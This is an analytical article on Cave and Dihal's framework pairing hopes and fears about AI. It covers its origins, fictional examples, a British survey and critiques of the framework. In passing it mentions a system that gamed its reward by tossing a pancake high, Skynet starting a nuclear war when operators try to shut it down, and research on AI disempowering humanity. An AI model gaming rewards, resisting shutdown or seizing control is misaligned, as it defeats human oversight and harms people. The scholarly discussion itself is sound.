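# Cave and Dihal's four pairs of hopes and fears about artificial intelligence

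## The study of stories about AI that led to the framework, 2017–2018

Cave and Dihal's four pairs classify the hopes and fears that people attach to artificial intelligence (AI). Each pair matches a hope with a fear: immortality (much longer lives) with inhumanity (losing one's human identity); ease (freedom from work) with obsolescence (becoming useless); gratification (the fulfilment of desires) with alienation (people no longer needing one another); and dominance (power over others) with uprising (machines turning against people). Cave and Dihal (2019) presented the pairs, which they call dichotomies, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, based on a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works. In their account, the hope and fear in each pair are linked by control, meaning people's power to decide what the machines do and what purposes they serve.

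The philosopher Stephen Cave spent nearly a decade as a policy adviser and diplomat in the British Foreign Office, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave* profile. Kanta Dihal trained in literature and, by her own account in Imperial College London's *Kanta Dihal*, wrote her doctorate on how people explain conflicting interpretations of quantum physics to adults and children. They worked together at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which opened in October 2016 with a ten-year, £10 million grant, as Huw Price wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. At the launch, the physicist Stephen Hawking predicted that AI would be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity", a clear example of the way of thinking that Cave and Dihal went on to study. The centre still quotes his prediction in *About the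 project*.

### The AI narratives project

In 2017 the centre joined with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to study AI narratives. An AI narrative is any account, fictional or not, that portrays machines as intelligent. The term covers Homer's poems, Terminator films, newspaper reports on machine learning and advertisements for voice assistants. Questions raised during the Royal Society's recent public dialogue on machine learning prompted the project.

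More than 150 people took part in four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018. They included AI researchers, literary scholars, historians, anthropologists, journalists, civil servants and people from industry. At the first workshop, participants discussed which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. At the second, two weeks later, scientists who had lived through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change described those arguments. The third, in July 2017, covered how stories influence the technology itself, and at the last, the results were presented to journalists, artists and science communicators. Cave, Dihal, Claire Craig of the Royal Society and four colleagues wrote up the discussions in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in December 2018.

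The team acknowledged that the document synthesised workshop discussions and was not a systematic review. Its findings therefore rest on the judgement of people who know the material well, not on a count of how many stories fit them.

The Royal Society team found that English-language stories tend to give intelligent machines a human body, and offered three explanations. People think of themselves as the cleverest animals, so they picture any other intelligence in their own image; the imagined machines often do human jobs, as the robot C-3PO does in *Star Wars* by translating; and film and television need actors. The bodies are often caricatures, either heavily muscled and violent like the Terminator or conventionally beautiful like Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*. Exceptions include the vast ruling Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. But the usual picture has little to do with the systems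 in use at the time, such as the software for detecting breast cancer or speeding up the response to floods that the Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) cited.

The team also found little variety in who writes these stories and who appears in them, partly because studios approve new films based on the financial success of earlier ones. The team suggested that dread of a superior machine intellect might echo the history of colonialism and patriarchy, in which one group justified its rule over another by claiming to be more intelligent. If so, the fear of uprising belongs to a particular history and may not be universal. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the report, pointed to Japan, where fiction more often shows the intelligent machine as a friend or tool, typically Doraemon, a robot cat.

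The remaining finding was that the stories tend to be extreme, either utopian or dystopian. The team noted that a perfect world makes a dull plot, so writers lean towards disaster. The number of frightening robots in fiction would therefore reflect what makes a good plot as well as what the public fears.

### The pairs in their early form

The framework first appeared in print in the discussion of extremes, but it had been taking shape for about eighteen months. Notes on the opening workshop, in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives Workshop 1*, already contain the central idea that the promise of "unprecedented luxury, ease or longevity" threatens to turn into human obsolescence and alienation. The notes list three promises and two dangers, without matching them one to one. By February 2018 Cave was giving a talk called "Hopes and Fears for AI: Four Dichotomies",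 which appears in the programme of the *AI Narratives Cambridge Interdisciplinary Performance Network Panel* (2018). Cave had therefore settled on four dichotomies a year before the paper with the 300 works appeared, but the dates don't show whether the survey produced the categories or filled in ones that Cave and Dihal already had.

The Royal Society report lists all eight hopes and fears. The hopes are that AI will defeat ageing and disease, free people from work, gratify desires "from entertainment to companionship", and contribute to powerful new means of defence and security. The fears are that people will lose their humanity, become obsolete, grow apart from each other, or end up enslaved or destroyed. "Defence and security" is milder than "dominance", the term in the 2019 paper, and makes the fourth hope sound more respectable. The report calls the fears the "flipsides" of the hopes,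 a word that asserts the pairing without explaining it.

Workshop participants repeatedly suggested that people view AI favourably or unfavourably depending on how much control they think someone has over it. Some quantitative evidence was consistent with this. Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, had analysed the Open Subtitles Corpus, a dataset of over 100,000 film subtitles, and found that control, or its loss, was a recurring motif in films about AI. The Royal Society's public dialogue had also found that members of the public were concerned about control.

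Recchia published the finished analysis in 2020, in a book that grew out of the project. Henrickson (2020), reviewing it, reported that many uses of the word "control" did correspond to fears, both of humans losing control and of AIs losing it. Recchia also complained that loss of control on screen means malfunctioning circuits and rebellion, whereas a real system is more likely to follow its instructions too well. For example, one system that was rewarded for keeping a pancake in the air threw it as high as it could.

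This is decent evidence that films about AI are preoccupied with control, but weaker evidence for the framework. A word's frequency shows what a film is about, but not that control turns each of the four hopes into its particular fear. We would also expect this preoccupation if the rebellion plot alone were very common.

### Three thousand years of imagined machines

Cave and Dihal came closer to an argument for pairing hopes with fears in *The automaton chronicles* (2018), a short historical essay for *Nature*. The essay opens with a probably apocryphal story about the philosopher René Descartes, whose daughter Francine died of scarlet fever at five. In the story, he had a clockwork double made of her and took it with him on a voyage to Sweden. The sailors opened the casket, the mechanical child sat up, and they threw it overboard. The same object inspires both a hope of undoing a death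 and revulsion, which is the pattern Cave and Dihal were looking for.

The oldest story Cave and Dihal found is in the *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE. Hephaestus, the disabled god of metalworking, has made golden attendants that help him in his forge and have understanding, speech and strength. In legend, he also made Talos, a bronze giant who patrols the shores of Crete and hurls boulders at invaders. They read these machines as expressing simple hopes for a servant who always obeys and a soldier who never tires.

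The darker stories came later. As Greek influence declined, western Europe lost the craft of automaton-making for perhaps a thousand years, while Byzantine and Islamic engineers continued to practise it. Around 850 the Banu Musa brothers, in what is now Iraq, described a water-powered organ in their *Book of Ingenious Devices*. Western Europeans came to associate such machines with foreigners and infidels, and viewed them with suspicion as well as awe. When interest revived in the thirteenth century, scholars such as Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus were each rumoured to have built a bronze head that could answer any question. These stories end with the head being destroyed, sometimes by a frightened layperson, and their moral is that no mortal should hold such power.

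By the eighteenth century the worry was deception, and some machines of the period did deceive people. Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck of 1739 appeared to eat and digest, but its droppings were pellets from a hidden compartment. The chess-playing Turk of 1770 had a man inside. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), a young man falls in love with the beautiful Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton, and kills himself. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", and its robots rise up and destroy their makers. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes these robots as artificial biological beings. On Cave and Dihal's reading, rebellion has been the most potent of the fears ever since, and its best-known later forms are HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in the Terminator films.

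They explain this by arguing that people want machines that can do everything people can do, and do it better. To be perfect servants, soldiers or lovers, the machines would need minds of their own, with intellect and agency. But a machine with a superior mind of its own is what people fear in HAL. Because people wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", their hopes keep threatening to turn into fears.

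This explains dominance and uprising convincingly, because the quality that makes the soldier useful also lets him mutiny. It explains the other pairs much less well. A medicine can stop ageing without a mind of its own, and a factory can make its workers redundant while remaining fully under human control. The *Nature* essay does not list the four pairs, although the Royal Society report refers readers to it for a summary of them.

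The Greek stories also fit the pairing a little awkwardly. If every hope contains its fear, these stories should show some sign of the fear, but Cave and Dihal present them as mostly straightforward hopes. One could fairly reply that the pairing concerns what a machine would need in order to fulfil the hope, and that a storyteller may not have noticed the danger. But if stories without the fear don't count against the pairing, it is harder to see how stories with the fear can count in its favour.

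### How stories could change a technology

The project had a practical reason for studying these stories. The Royal Society team argued that most people know little about how AI works, so they judge it by the applications they have used and the stories they have heard. The team thought those stories mostly concerned either a small part of current research or things that were decades or centuries away. It argued that policymakers then respond to the same stories, either because the public believes them or because they believe them themselves.

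Utopian stories about AI do harm by creating expectations that the technology can't yet meet, and developers raise those expectations further by over-promising. Research money goes to whatever is prominent, at the expense of other fields. Governments may also neglect a promising sector that needs rules or support. When the results disappoint, the bubble bursts and the public loses confidence.

False fears, such as worries about humanoid robots, leave the public with less attention for biased decisions, privacy or the robustness of digital infrastructure. People may also reject a technology that would have helped. Legislators may stifle an industry with regulation, or spend their time regulating something that never needed it.

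All of this assumes that somebody can tell false hopes and fears from sound ones. In 2018 the team was relying on its own sense of what lay decades away, which is a weak basis for that judgment in a field that changes this fast.

Nuclear power was the main example. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Such excitement led people to expect quick advances. The science progressed more slowly, and the disappointment affected policy and investment by governments and companies. Critics were still quoting Strauss's promise decades later as a classic example of an inflated claim. Fear of the mushroom cloud and invisible radiation also shaped how governments weighed the risks and what regulations they wrote.

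The Royal Society team conceded, though, that the fear had done some good. Some workshop participants said it had helped make safety part of the culture among the people who researched and built the reactors, and the report lists among its lessons for AI that extreme fear can get safety considered early. A frightening story can therefore be both exaggerated and useful, so exaggeration alone doesn't make it harmful. The nuclear case is also an imperfect match for AI, since the fear came from real events, first Hiroshima and later Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and didn't depend on fiction.

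There is less direct evidence that fiction shapes AI. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal said that a 100-page US Navy report had cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Dihal pointed out that Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device, and that there would be no story if they worked perfectly. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading and identified six areas in which literature plays a role, including career choice and research focus. Twenty interviews can establish that the influence exists, but not how large it is or whether the same people would have built the same systems without the novels.

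In *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, Mateo Sanguino (2025) used yearly counts of AI films and AI laws from 2017 to 2024 to test whether films help to predict regulation. In this method, a Granger test, films count as a predictor if adding last year's films to last year's laws improves the prediction of this year's laws. The paper reports that they do, with a test statistic of 7.66 and a p-value of 0.0056, and warns that prediction is not causation. Eight data points are very little evidence, but a worse problem is that recomputing the one-year test from the published counts gives 7.66 only when laws are used to predict films, the reverse of the reported result. When films are used to predict laws, the statistic falls to about 0.2, which is far from significant.

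## The four pairs as the 2019 paper sets them out

Cave and Dihal published *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2019. In *Scary Robots*, an article about a survey of the British public, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain how each hope leads to its fear. The account below is based on the 2019 paper's abstract and that article, while the stories that illustrate it come from other sources.

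### From each hope to its fear

Cave and colleagues trace the hope of immortality to the basic drive to stay alive and healthy, and suggest that AI might serve it through personalised medicine and drug discovery. This hope leads to inhumanity if people who pursue an ever longer life become more machine than human. L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900) illustrates this. A woodcutter with an enchanted axe chops off his own limbs one by one, and a tinsmith replaces each of them, then his head, then the rest of his body. The Tin Woodman is proud that the axe can no longer hurt him, but his new body has no heart, and he stops caring whether he marries the woman he loved. The Royal Society team counted cyborgs as intelligent machines, a definition that narrowly includes him.

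Ease can become obsolescence because someone who hoped to be free from work may end up unemployed. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) finds this change in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a play better known for its rebellion. Harry Domin, who runs the robot factory, promises such abundance that nobody will be poor or need a job. Instead, the workers lose their jobs, while the few people who own the factory gain enormous wealth and power.

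Gratification is the hope that people would spend their free time on whatever gives them pleasure, with AI helping, for instance as a perfect friend. Alienation follows if people come to prefer such artificially perfect company to each other. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", which Cave and Dihal read as a story about deception, illustrates alienation at least as well. Before Nathanael falls for the automaton Olimpia, he is engaged to Clara, a sensible woman. When she tells him to throw his gloomy writing in the fire, he calls her a lifeless automaton. He later reads to Olimpia for hours and takes her silence, broken only by an occasional "Ach!", for profound understanding.

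The pursuit of dominance leads to uprising when the power people have built turns on them. In the Terminator films, the military defence network Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down.

Cave and colleagues also arrange the hopes in a sequence. People want to stay alive, then to be free of work, then to enjoy their free time, and finally to protect their pleasant life by force. The sequence offers a reason for having these four hopes, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the 300 works. People can also have a later hope before an earlier one is fulfilled. A lonely person with a full-time job may want an artificial friend, and armies want better weapons whether or not people at home have stopped working. No comparable sequence connects the fears.

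### The instability argument

Cave and Dihal claimed that the hopes "contain inherent instabilities", a phrase Cave and colleagues quote. To fulfil a hope, people must build a machine with certain abilities and give it a certain role. The same machine in that role can also bring about the matching fear, and which of the two happens depends on control. This is a stronger claim than that stories about AI contain both hopes and fears, which wouldn't show that they come in pairs, since most technologies inspire both.

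This is a claim about what could happen, so a society that gained ease without obsolescence wouldn't refute it. That also makes the claim rather weak. Flight makes plane crashes possible, but few people would call the hope of flying unstable for that reason. For the argument to support four separate pairs, each hope has to lead to its own fear more readily than to the other three fears.

Some of the connections run between pairs rather than within them. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars of AI and related fields. One of them, a social scientist, pointed out that the same technology detects movement in a drone's video feed and helps to analyse CT and MRI scans in hospitals. Here, a condition for longer life is also a condition for military power. The danger is to people under the drone, not that patients will become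 machines.

In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal gave a more specific reason why the hopes are unstable. A machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil them, but those qualities also give it the autonomy to choose not to, which makes it unpredictable. Her argument closely follows that of the *Nature* essay.

Dihal's explanation of uprising applies to any machine with a mind of its own, whether people built it as a soldier, a servant, a doctor or a lover. If Dihal is right, all four hopes should lead to uprising, and many stories do go that way. The University of Cambridge feature on the project describes the television series *Westworld* and *Humans* as worlds where replicants satisfy every need and desire until they reject their servitude. In these series, gratification leads to uprising without alienation. The robots in *R.U.R.* are factory labour, so ease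 leads to uprising there too.

Hermann (2021) offers a rival explanation for this autonomy in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, arguing that science fiction tells dramas for a human audience and often makes AI human-like or autonomous so that the drama works. On this view, Skynet has a will of its own because the story needs a villain, while a real air-defence system might not need a will at all.

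### Fears that need no disobedience

Inhumanity, obsolescence and alienation can all happen even when the machine does exactly what people ask. Each needs its own explanation, different from Dihal's.

Of the four fears, inhumanity has the loosest connection to its paired hope, immortality. The Tin Woodman lost his heart because the tinsmith succeeded in replacing his body with tin, but replacing the body is only one way to live longer. A drug that added thirty healthy years to everyone's life would fulfil much of the hope without making anyone more machine than human, and Cave and colleagues include drugs among their examples. So the hope can generally be fulfilled without creating the conditions for the fear. One could defend the pairing by arguing that a person who lived for a thousand years would change beyond recognition, whatever kept them alive. That may well be true, but then the threat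 to identity would come from the length of the life rather than from the machine.

Ease and obsolescence describe the same situation, because if machines do all the work, nobody needs human workers. Cave and colleagues come close to saying this when they suggest that a hope and its fear may share one underlying scenario, such as AI taking over more human jobs, and that people respond to it according to their predispositions. This differs from the idea that a hope is unstable, which means that it may turn into its fear. A shared scenario already contains both, and whether it is welcome depends on things like who still has an income.

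A second danger of ease is dependence. In Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind*, Cave says that every technical advance brings "both power and dependence". He gives the example of Google Maps, which works as intended and lets us always find our way, but we have forgotten how to read the moss on the trees. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", which the Royal Society team mentions as a rare case of AI without a body, shows an extreme form of dependence. Humanity relies on a vast machine and worships it until it fails, and people lose control without the machine rebelling.

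Alienation is the oddest case, because disobedience might prevent it. An artificial friend that was sometimes busy, bored or cross would give its owner a reason to see other people. Olimpia is dangerous to Nathanael because she never objects to anything. The instability argument works better for alienation than for any other fear except uprising, because perfect responsiveness both fulfils the hope and produces the fear, though the machine's autonomy plays no part in this.

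Writers on the long-term risks of AI have worried about similar outcomes. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of arguments about machines that surpass human intelligence, considers an AI that concludes it would be best for people to put them all on hallucinogenic drugs. It also uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "false utopia", a state that we might judge desirable but that permanently lacks things essential to human flourishing. A false utopia is gratification gone wrong on the largest scale, and an AI may cause it while trying to help people.

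The same review reports that nearly all serious hypotheses about such machines reject the idea of a robot uprising and attribute the danger to indifference rather than malevolence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise calls "Will AI Hate Humanity?" the wrong question, and treats permanent human disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction. So people could lose their power over machines without a revolt like Skynet's. The word "uprising" fits the fear shown in films better than the one many researchers hold.

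### What control means, and who has it

Control is supposed to link all four pairs, and it easily fits the fear of uprising, in which people lose control of the machines. For example, Skynet ignores an order from its operators.

Nathanael's case is harder to describe in these terms, because an owner who prefers an obedient machine to human company could switch it off at any moment but doesn't want to. The University of Cambridge feature mentions two forms of the worry about control: a tool that we are unable to master, and a tool that acquires agency and turns against us. Neither fits someone who has mastered the tool and likes it too much. This person lacks self-control, or perhaps foresight. Society as a whole may be unable to stop a drift away from human company that each of its members finds pleasant.

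All four fears involve a loss of control if control is defined broadly enough to mean people's power over their own future. But a loss of control in that sense also includes plague, bankruptcy and almost anything else people would have avoided if they could, so it no longer explains why a particular hope turned into a particular fear.

Obsolescence raises a further problem, because one person can gain ease while another becomes obsolete. Suppose an insurance company replaces a hundred clerks with a program. The company controls the program completely, and the program does what the company wants. The clerks never had control over it, so they have not lost any. The hope of ease comes true for the company at the same time as the fear of obsolescence comes true for the clerks.

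The language of instability suggests that the party who holds the hope is also the one harmed when it fails. Cave and colleagues write of "a person" who risks losing their identity in pursuit of a longer life, of "humans" who become alienated from each other, and of "a people" whose power turns on them. This is reasonable enough for immortality, because the patient who wants the longer life is the one who risks becoming a machine. It isn't for ease, because the benefit and the harm can fall on different people. In Heffernan's account of *R.U.R.*, the owners' control over the robots makes the owners rich and the workers redundant.

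The Royal Society team had seen this question arise in the history of genetically modified crops. People asked who was developing the crops and who would benefit, and much of the argument was about the power of multinational companies. The team compared this directly with AI, noting a widespread fear that a few powerful corporations or nations would control it.

The four pairs leave out the fear felt by people who have someone else's weapons pointed at them. Cave and Dihal pair dominance, meaning power over others, with uprising, which is the dominant side's fear that its own weapons will turn on it. The University of Cambridge feature gave "dominance vs subjugation" as an example of the dichotomies the team was finding. Unlike "uprising", "subjugation" would have covered people who live under somebody else's machines. In Heffernan's summary of *R.U.R.*, governments use the robots as soldiers,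 and the robots kill humans who rebel, so at that point humans are rising up and the machines are suppressing them.

Cave and Dihal might answer that they were classifying what people imagine, and that people do tend to imagine humanity on one side and machines on the other. This is a fair defence of the categories, but it may take the stories too literally. Rogue machines such as Skynet can also be metaphors for inhumane institutions and ideologies, according to Elephant in the Lab's *AI, science fiction and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*. If so, some stories about machines that escape human control are really about employers, armies or states that other people can no longer control.

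### The limits of the 300-work survey

The abstract refers to fundamental hopes and fears in "imaginings of AI", without naming a culture. Cave and colleagues more carefully describe the framework as a claim about Anglophone Western narratives. This limit matters most for the word "fundamental", because the drive to stay alive is presumably universal, but the fear of becoming part machine or the suspicion of an artificial friend may not be.

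The categories also depend on interpretation. Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works, but that number doesn't show how neatly the works fit the categories, or whether someone else would have sorted them into the same four pairs. Some of the categories are hard to separate even by their definitions. The abstract explains obsolescence as the fear of becoming redundant and alienation as the fear that humans will become redundant to each other, so a story about a nurse whose patients prefer a robot could go under either.

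Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, took a more formal approach. Working with critics and writers, they chose 115 AI systems from science fiction, described them by nine elements and grouped them computationally. People still have to judge which systems and elements to use, but other researchers can inspect those choices and repeat the calculation to check the groups. The study sorted kinds of machine, whereas Cave and Dihal sorted kinds of hope and fear.

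Heffernan objects that such broad categories lose the cultural and historical nuances of the stories, and that Cave and Dihal mix fiction with non-fiction as though the two worked in the same way. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Heffernan discusses at length, shows how treating fiction as non-fiction can mislead. The people of Erewhon fear that machines will evolve and take over, so they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler insisted that he was joking about the "specious misuse of analogy" and had applied Darwin's theory to machines because it didn't fit. But in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel seriously when he wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

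A survey that listed both Butler and Turing under the fear of uprising would count a satire of that fear as an example of it. This matters less if the survey is meant to study influence, since Turing's reading of Butler had consequences whatever Butler meant. But the number of works containing a fear is still a poor guide to how many of their writers held it.

Some worries, such as biased decisions and threats to privacy, do not fit easily into any pair. The Royal Society team remarked that such issues are harder to turn into compelling stories, so a framework built from stories will tend to miss them. The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 saw similar gaps and wanted more stories about social justice (including systemic bias), the environment, and everyday uses of AI such as cooking and gardening. Chubb and colleagues did not check these impressions against a collection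 of actual stories.

When asked directly, people name some fears that the four pairs leave out. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) had 330 Americans write down their hopes and fears, and grouped the answers into themes. The most common theme, with 144 occurrences, was job loss, which is Cave and Dihal's fear of obsolescence. The hope that AI would take over repetitive tasks, with 65, clearly corresponds to their hope for ease. But 66 answers concerned irresponsible use, such as crime, unauthorised surveillance and exploitation by companies and governments, and another 55 concerned misinformation, including fake videos of public figures and AI that imitates the voices of loved ones.

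Cave and Dihal claimed to have categorised only "some of the fundamental hopes and fears", so these answers don't refute them. The answers do show the framework's limits. When a criminal uses a cloned voice to trick someone's grandmother, the AI has not rebelled, made her redundant or replaced her family in her affections.

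## How the Cambridge centre tested and extended the framework, 2019–2023

### A survey of the British public

Cave and Dihal had drawn the four pairs from published works, which did not show whether the public shared these hopes and fears. With Kate Coughlan of the BBC, they wrote a one-sentence statement of each hope and fear and surveyed people in Britain about all eight. The market research agency GfK ran the survey online for the BBC with a panel chosen to resemble the UK population, and 1,078 people completed it.

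About 85% of respondents had heard of AI, and only they answered the later questions. Cave and colleagues first asked them to describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, and the phrase "scary robots" in the article's title comes from one of them. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, of whom six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. This low number is weak evidence against the idea that stories shape what people think, because the researchers asked people what AI is, not where they had got their ideas.

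Respondents then read a working definition of AI and saw the eight statements separately, in random order, with no label marking them as hopes or fears. They said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, and rated how they felt about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). They also rated how likely it was to come true and said whether they expected it to affect them in their lifetime. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, and "excited" and "likely" mean 8 to 10.

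| Statement | What AI might do | Recognised | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Revolutionise medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Make us over-reliant and replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
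| Gratification | Become the perfect friend, ready to meet our every desire | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Cater to our desires so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military power with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern, and fewer than a third of respondents were excited about either. Cave and colleagues concluded that the British had a markedly negative view of AI. But respondents rated no fear as more likely than its matching hope, so their expectations were less negative than their feelings. A later King's College London survey, which Euronews (2026) reported in May 2026, asked different questions but also found more fear than excitement. Four in ten of its respondents said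 that AI had more disadvantages than advantages.

### Whether the answers support the pairs

Although the survey had separated the hopes from the fears, Cave and colleagues saw signs that the public perceives them as pairs. One was that people recognised the two halves of each pair about equally often: ease (53%) and obsolescence (55%), dominance (30%) and uprising (44%), gratification (16%) and alienation (20%), and immortality (19%) and inhumanity (13%).

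There are 24 ways to match four hopes with four fears, and for each one we can add up the four gaps in recognition between a hope and its paired fear. Cave and Dihal's matching has a total gap of 26 points, while the average over all 24 is 73. Only one matching has a smaller total, at 20 points, and it differs from theirs only in swapping the partners of immortality and gratification. Their pairs are therefore much closer in recognition than most alternatives, although a matching chosen at random has a 1 in 12 chance of doing at least as well.

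This is weak evidence at best that fulfilling a hope makes its fear possible, because the two halves of a pair are about the same subject. Anyone who has read about AI and work has probably met both the cheerful version and the gloomy one. We would find the same closeness between hearing that cars get people to work and hearing that they cause traffic jams. This closeness shows only that the topics go together in public discussion.

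The wording of the statements probably also brought the results within each pair closer together. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that four statements described extreme outcomes, such as living forever or having a perfect friend, while the others described gradual change. The extreme four were immortality, inhumanity, gratification and alienation, which people also recognised least. These four make up two of the pairs, so both halves of every pair had the same kind of wording. Of the 24 ways to match the hopes with the fears, four keep extreme statements with extreme ones and gradual with gradual, and their average gap is only 32 points. Most of the closeness comes from this split, and would be there even if the pairs within each group were wrong.

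Similar totals also don't mean that the same people recognised both halves of a pair. The 30% who had heard of dominance and the 44% who had heard of uprising could be entirely different people. The article doesn't report how many recognised both, which would be a better test, but its breakdown by social group gives a rough substitute. Men were more likely than women to have heard of dominance (37% against 23%) and of uprising (48% against 39%), as we would expect if people who hear of one tend to hear of the other. But men were also more likely to have heard of immortality, with no significant difference for inhumanity, though so few people had heard of inhumanity that the survey might have missed a real difference. Awareness of ease varied with age and social class, while awareness of obsolescence did not vary significantly with either.

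The other sign was that two of the supposed hopes worried people. The statement for gratification, about a perfect friend, contains nothing obviously bad, yet 30% of respondents were concerned and only 11% excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw a bad side to the scenario despite its cheerful wording. They may be right, but they didn't ask people to explain their reaction to each statement. Some may have feared that humans would drift apart, and others may have disliked the idea of a device that is always listening.

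Cave and colleagues offer several explanations for people's concern about dominance. People might not identify with "their" military, might feel they have no say in what it does, or might object to machines that select and kill people. These are all good reasons to worry about AI weapons, but none involves a fear that the weapons will rebel. Concern about dominance is therefore poor evidence for pairing dominance with uprising.

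Cave and colleagues also argue that the idea of unstable hopes is supported by their finding that concern exceeded excitement on average. But half of the eight statements were fears, so we would expect concern to be higher. For the four hopes alone, the average is 24.5% concerned and 20.5% excited, a much narrower margin than across all eight.

The figures don't fit well with their further suggestion that many people respond to a shared scenario regardless of how it is framed. Obsolescence worried 51% of respondents and ease only 13%. Alienation worried 51% and gratification 30%. Some people may have ignored the framing, but it clearly made a large difference to others.

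### Problems with the statements and the scores

Several statements don't express the hope or fear they stand for. Cave and colleagues admit that, through an oversight, the obsolescence statement covered relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation. It also began with over-reliance on machines, which is a separate worry. Somebody who ticked "concerned" could have had any of these in mind, and the obsolescence statement tied with alienation for the most concern.

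Cave and Dihal defined ease as a life free of work, but the survey statement was only that computers would do more tasks for us, which is true even of a voice assistant. Probably few people found that alarming. The uprising statement was about computers becoming "more powerful than us", which could happen without them disobeying anyone. The immortality statement was about medicine and the inhumanity statement was about enhanced bodies, so respondents had no particular reason to connect them.

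Some of the published average scores are also hard to reconcile with the percentages. The average for immortality is 7. If everyone had chosen the highest score in their group (10 for excited, 7 for in between and 3 for concerned), the average would be 6.9, so a rounded 7 is possible only if nearly everyone scored near the top of their group. Scores in the middle of each group would give about 5.6. Missing answers don't explain the discrepancy, because leaving them out can't raise the maximum above 6.9.

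The average score for gratification is 6, just above the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so by that measure people were neutral or slightly excited about a perfect artificial friend. The percentages, which are easier to interpret, show that people were more concerned than excited. The survey's strongest evidence for the pairs depends on which measure we believe.

### Influence over AI

The survey question closest to the framework's idea of control asked whether people felt able to influence how AI develops, and 61.8% said they did not. Some blamed their age ("Who is going to listen to an 80 year old?"). Others thought the technology would advance regardless, or said nobody ever asks for their opinion. Respondents saw companies, scientists and governments as in charge, although one thought governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

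If control matters in the way the framework claims, people who feel they have some influence should worry less about the same statement. Cave and colleagues collected the answers needed to check this, but they report only that feeling powerless was unrelated to which of the statements people had heard of. They also cite earlier research that found people would be more likely to support uses of AI if they had more agency, which is consistent with the framework's claim.

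The question also measured a citizen's influence over an industry, which is different from anyone's control over a machine. A respondent who wrote that "companies will go ahead regardless" was worried that the companies had control of their AI, not that they had lost it.

### Immortality and revolt in *AI Narratives*

The centre's next large publication was the 2020 book that contained Recchia's study of film subtitles. The contents list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives* shows sixteen chapters, arranged by historical period and then by theme rather than by the four pairs. But Cave and Dihal each wrote a chapter about one side of the framework, and both chapters alter it.

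Cave (2020), in *AI: Artificial Immortality and Narratives of Mind Uploading*, distinguished two ways people imagine AI defeating death, by turning the body into a machine or by uploading the mind to a computer. He concentrated on uploading and compared non-fiction with fiction. Technologists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil promise boundless wish fulfilment and assume that technology will improve exponentially and that the person will survive the transfer. Novelists including William Gibson, Greg Egan and Pat Cadigan complicate these claims with difficulties that Cave grouped into problems of identity, stability and substrate.

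Uploading supports the first pair, immortality and inhumanity, better than medicine does, because an upload might be a copy with a dead person's memories. The procedure meant to grant immortality could then be what kills the person, which links the hope and the fear much more closely than the survey's two statements do. But in Cave's account the hope comes largely from technologists and the doubts largely from novelists, so the pair may reflect a disagreement between two groups of writers rather than a tension that each group feels. Boundless wish fulfilment also sounds more like gratification than immortality.

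Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* (2020) is harder to fit to the four pairs because it links the hope for ease to the fear of uprising, which the framework pairs with dominance. Dihal observes that people who achieved a life of ease did so by making an exploited underclass do the work. She argues that giving a machine a mind raises different ethical questions from giving it muscle power, because a machine with a mind might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. She develops the argument through Čapek's *R.U.R.*, Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels (2014–2016). Henrickson quotes her conclusion that uprising stories "reflect much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools".

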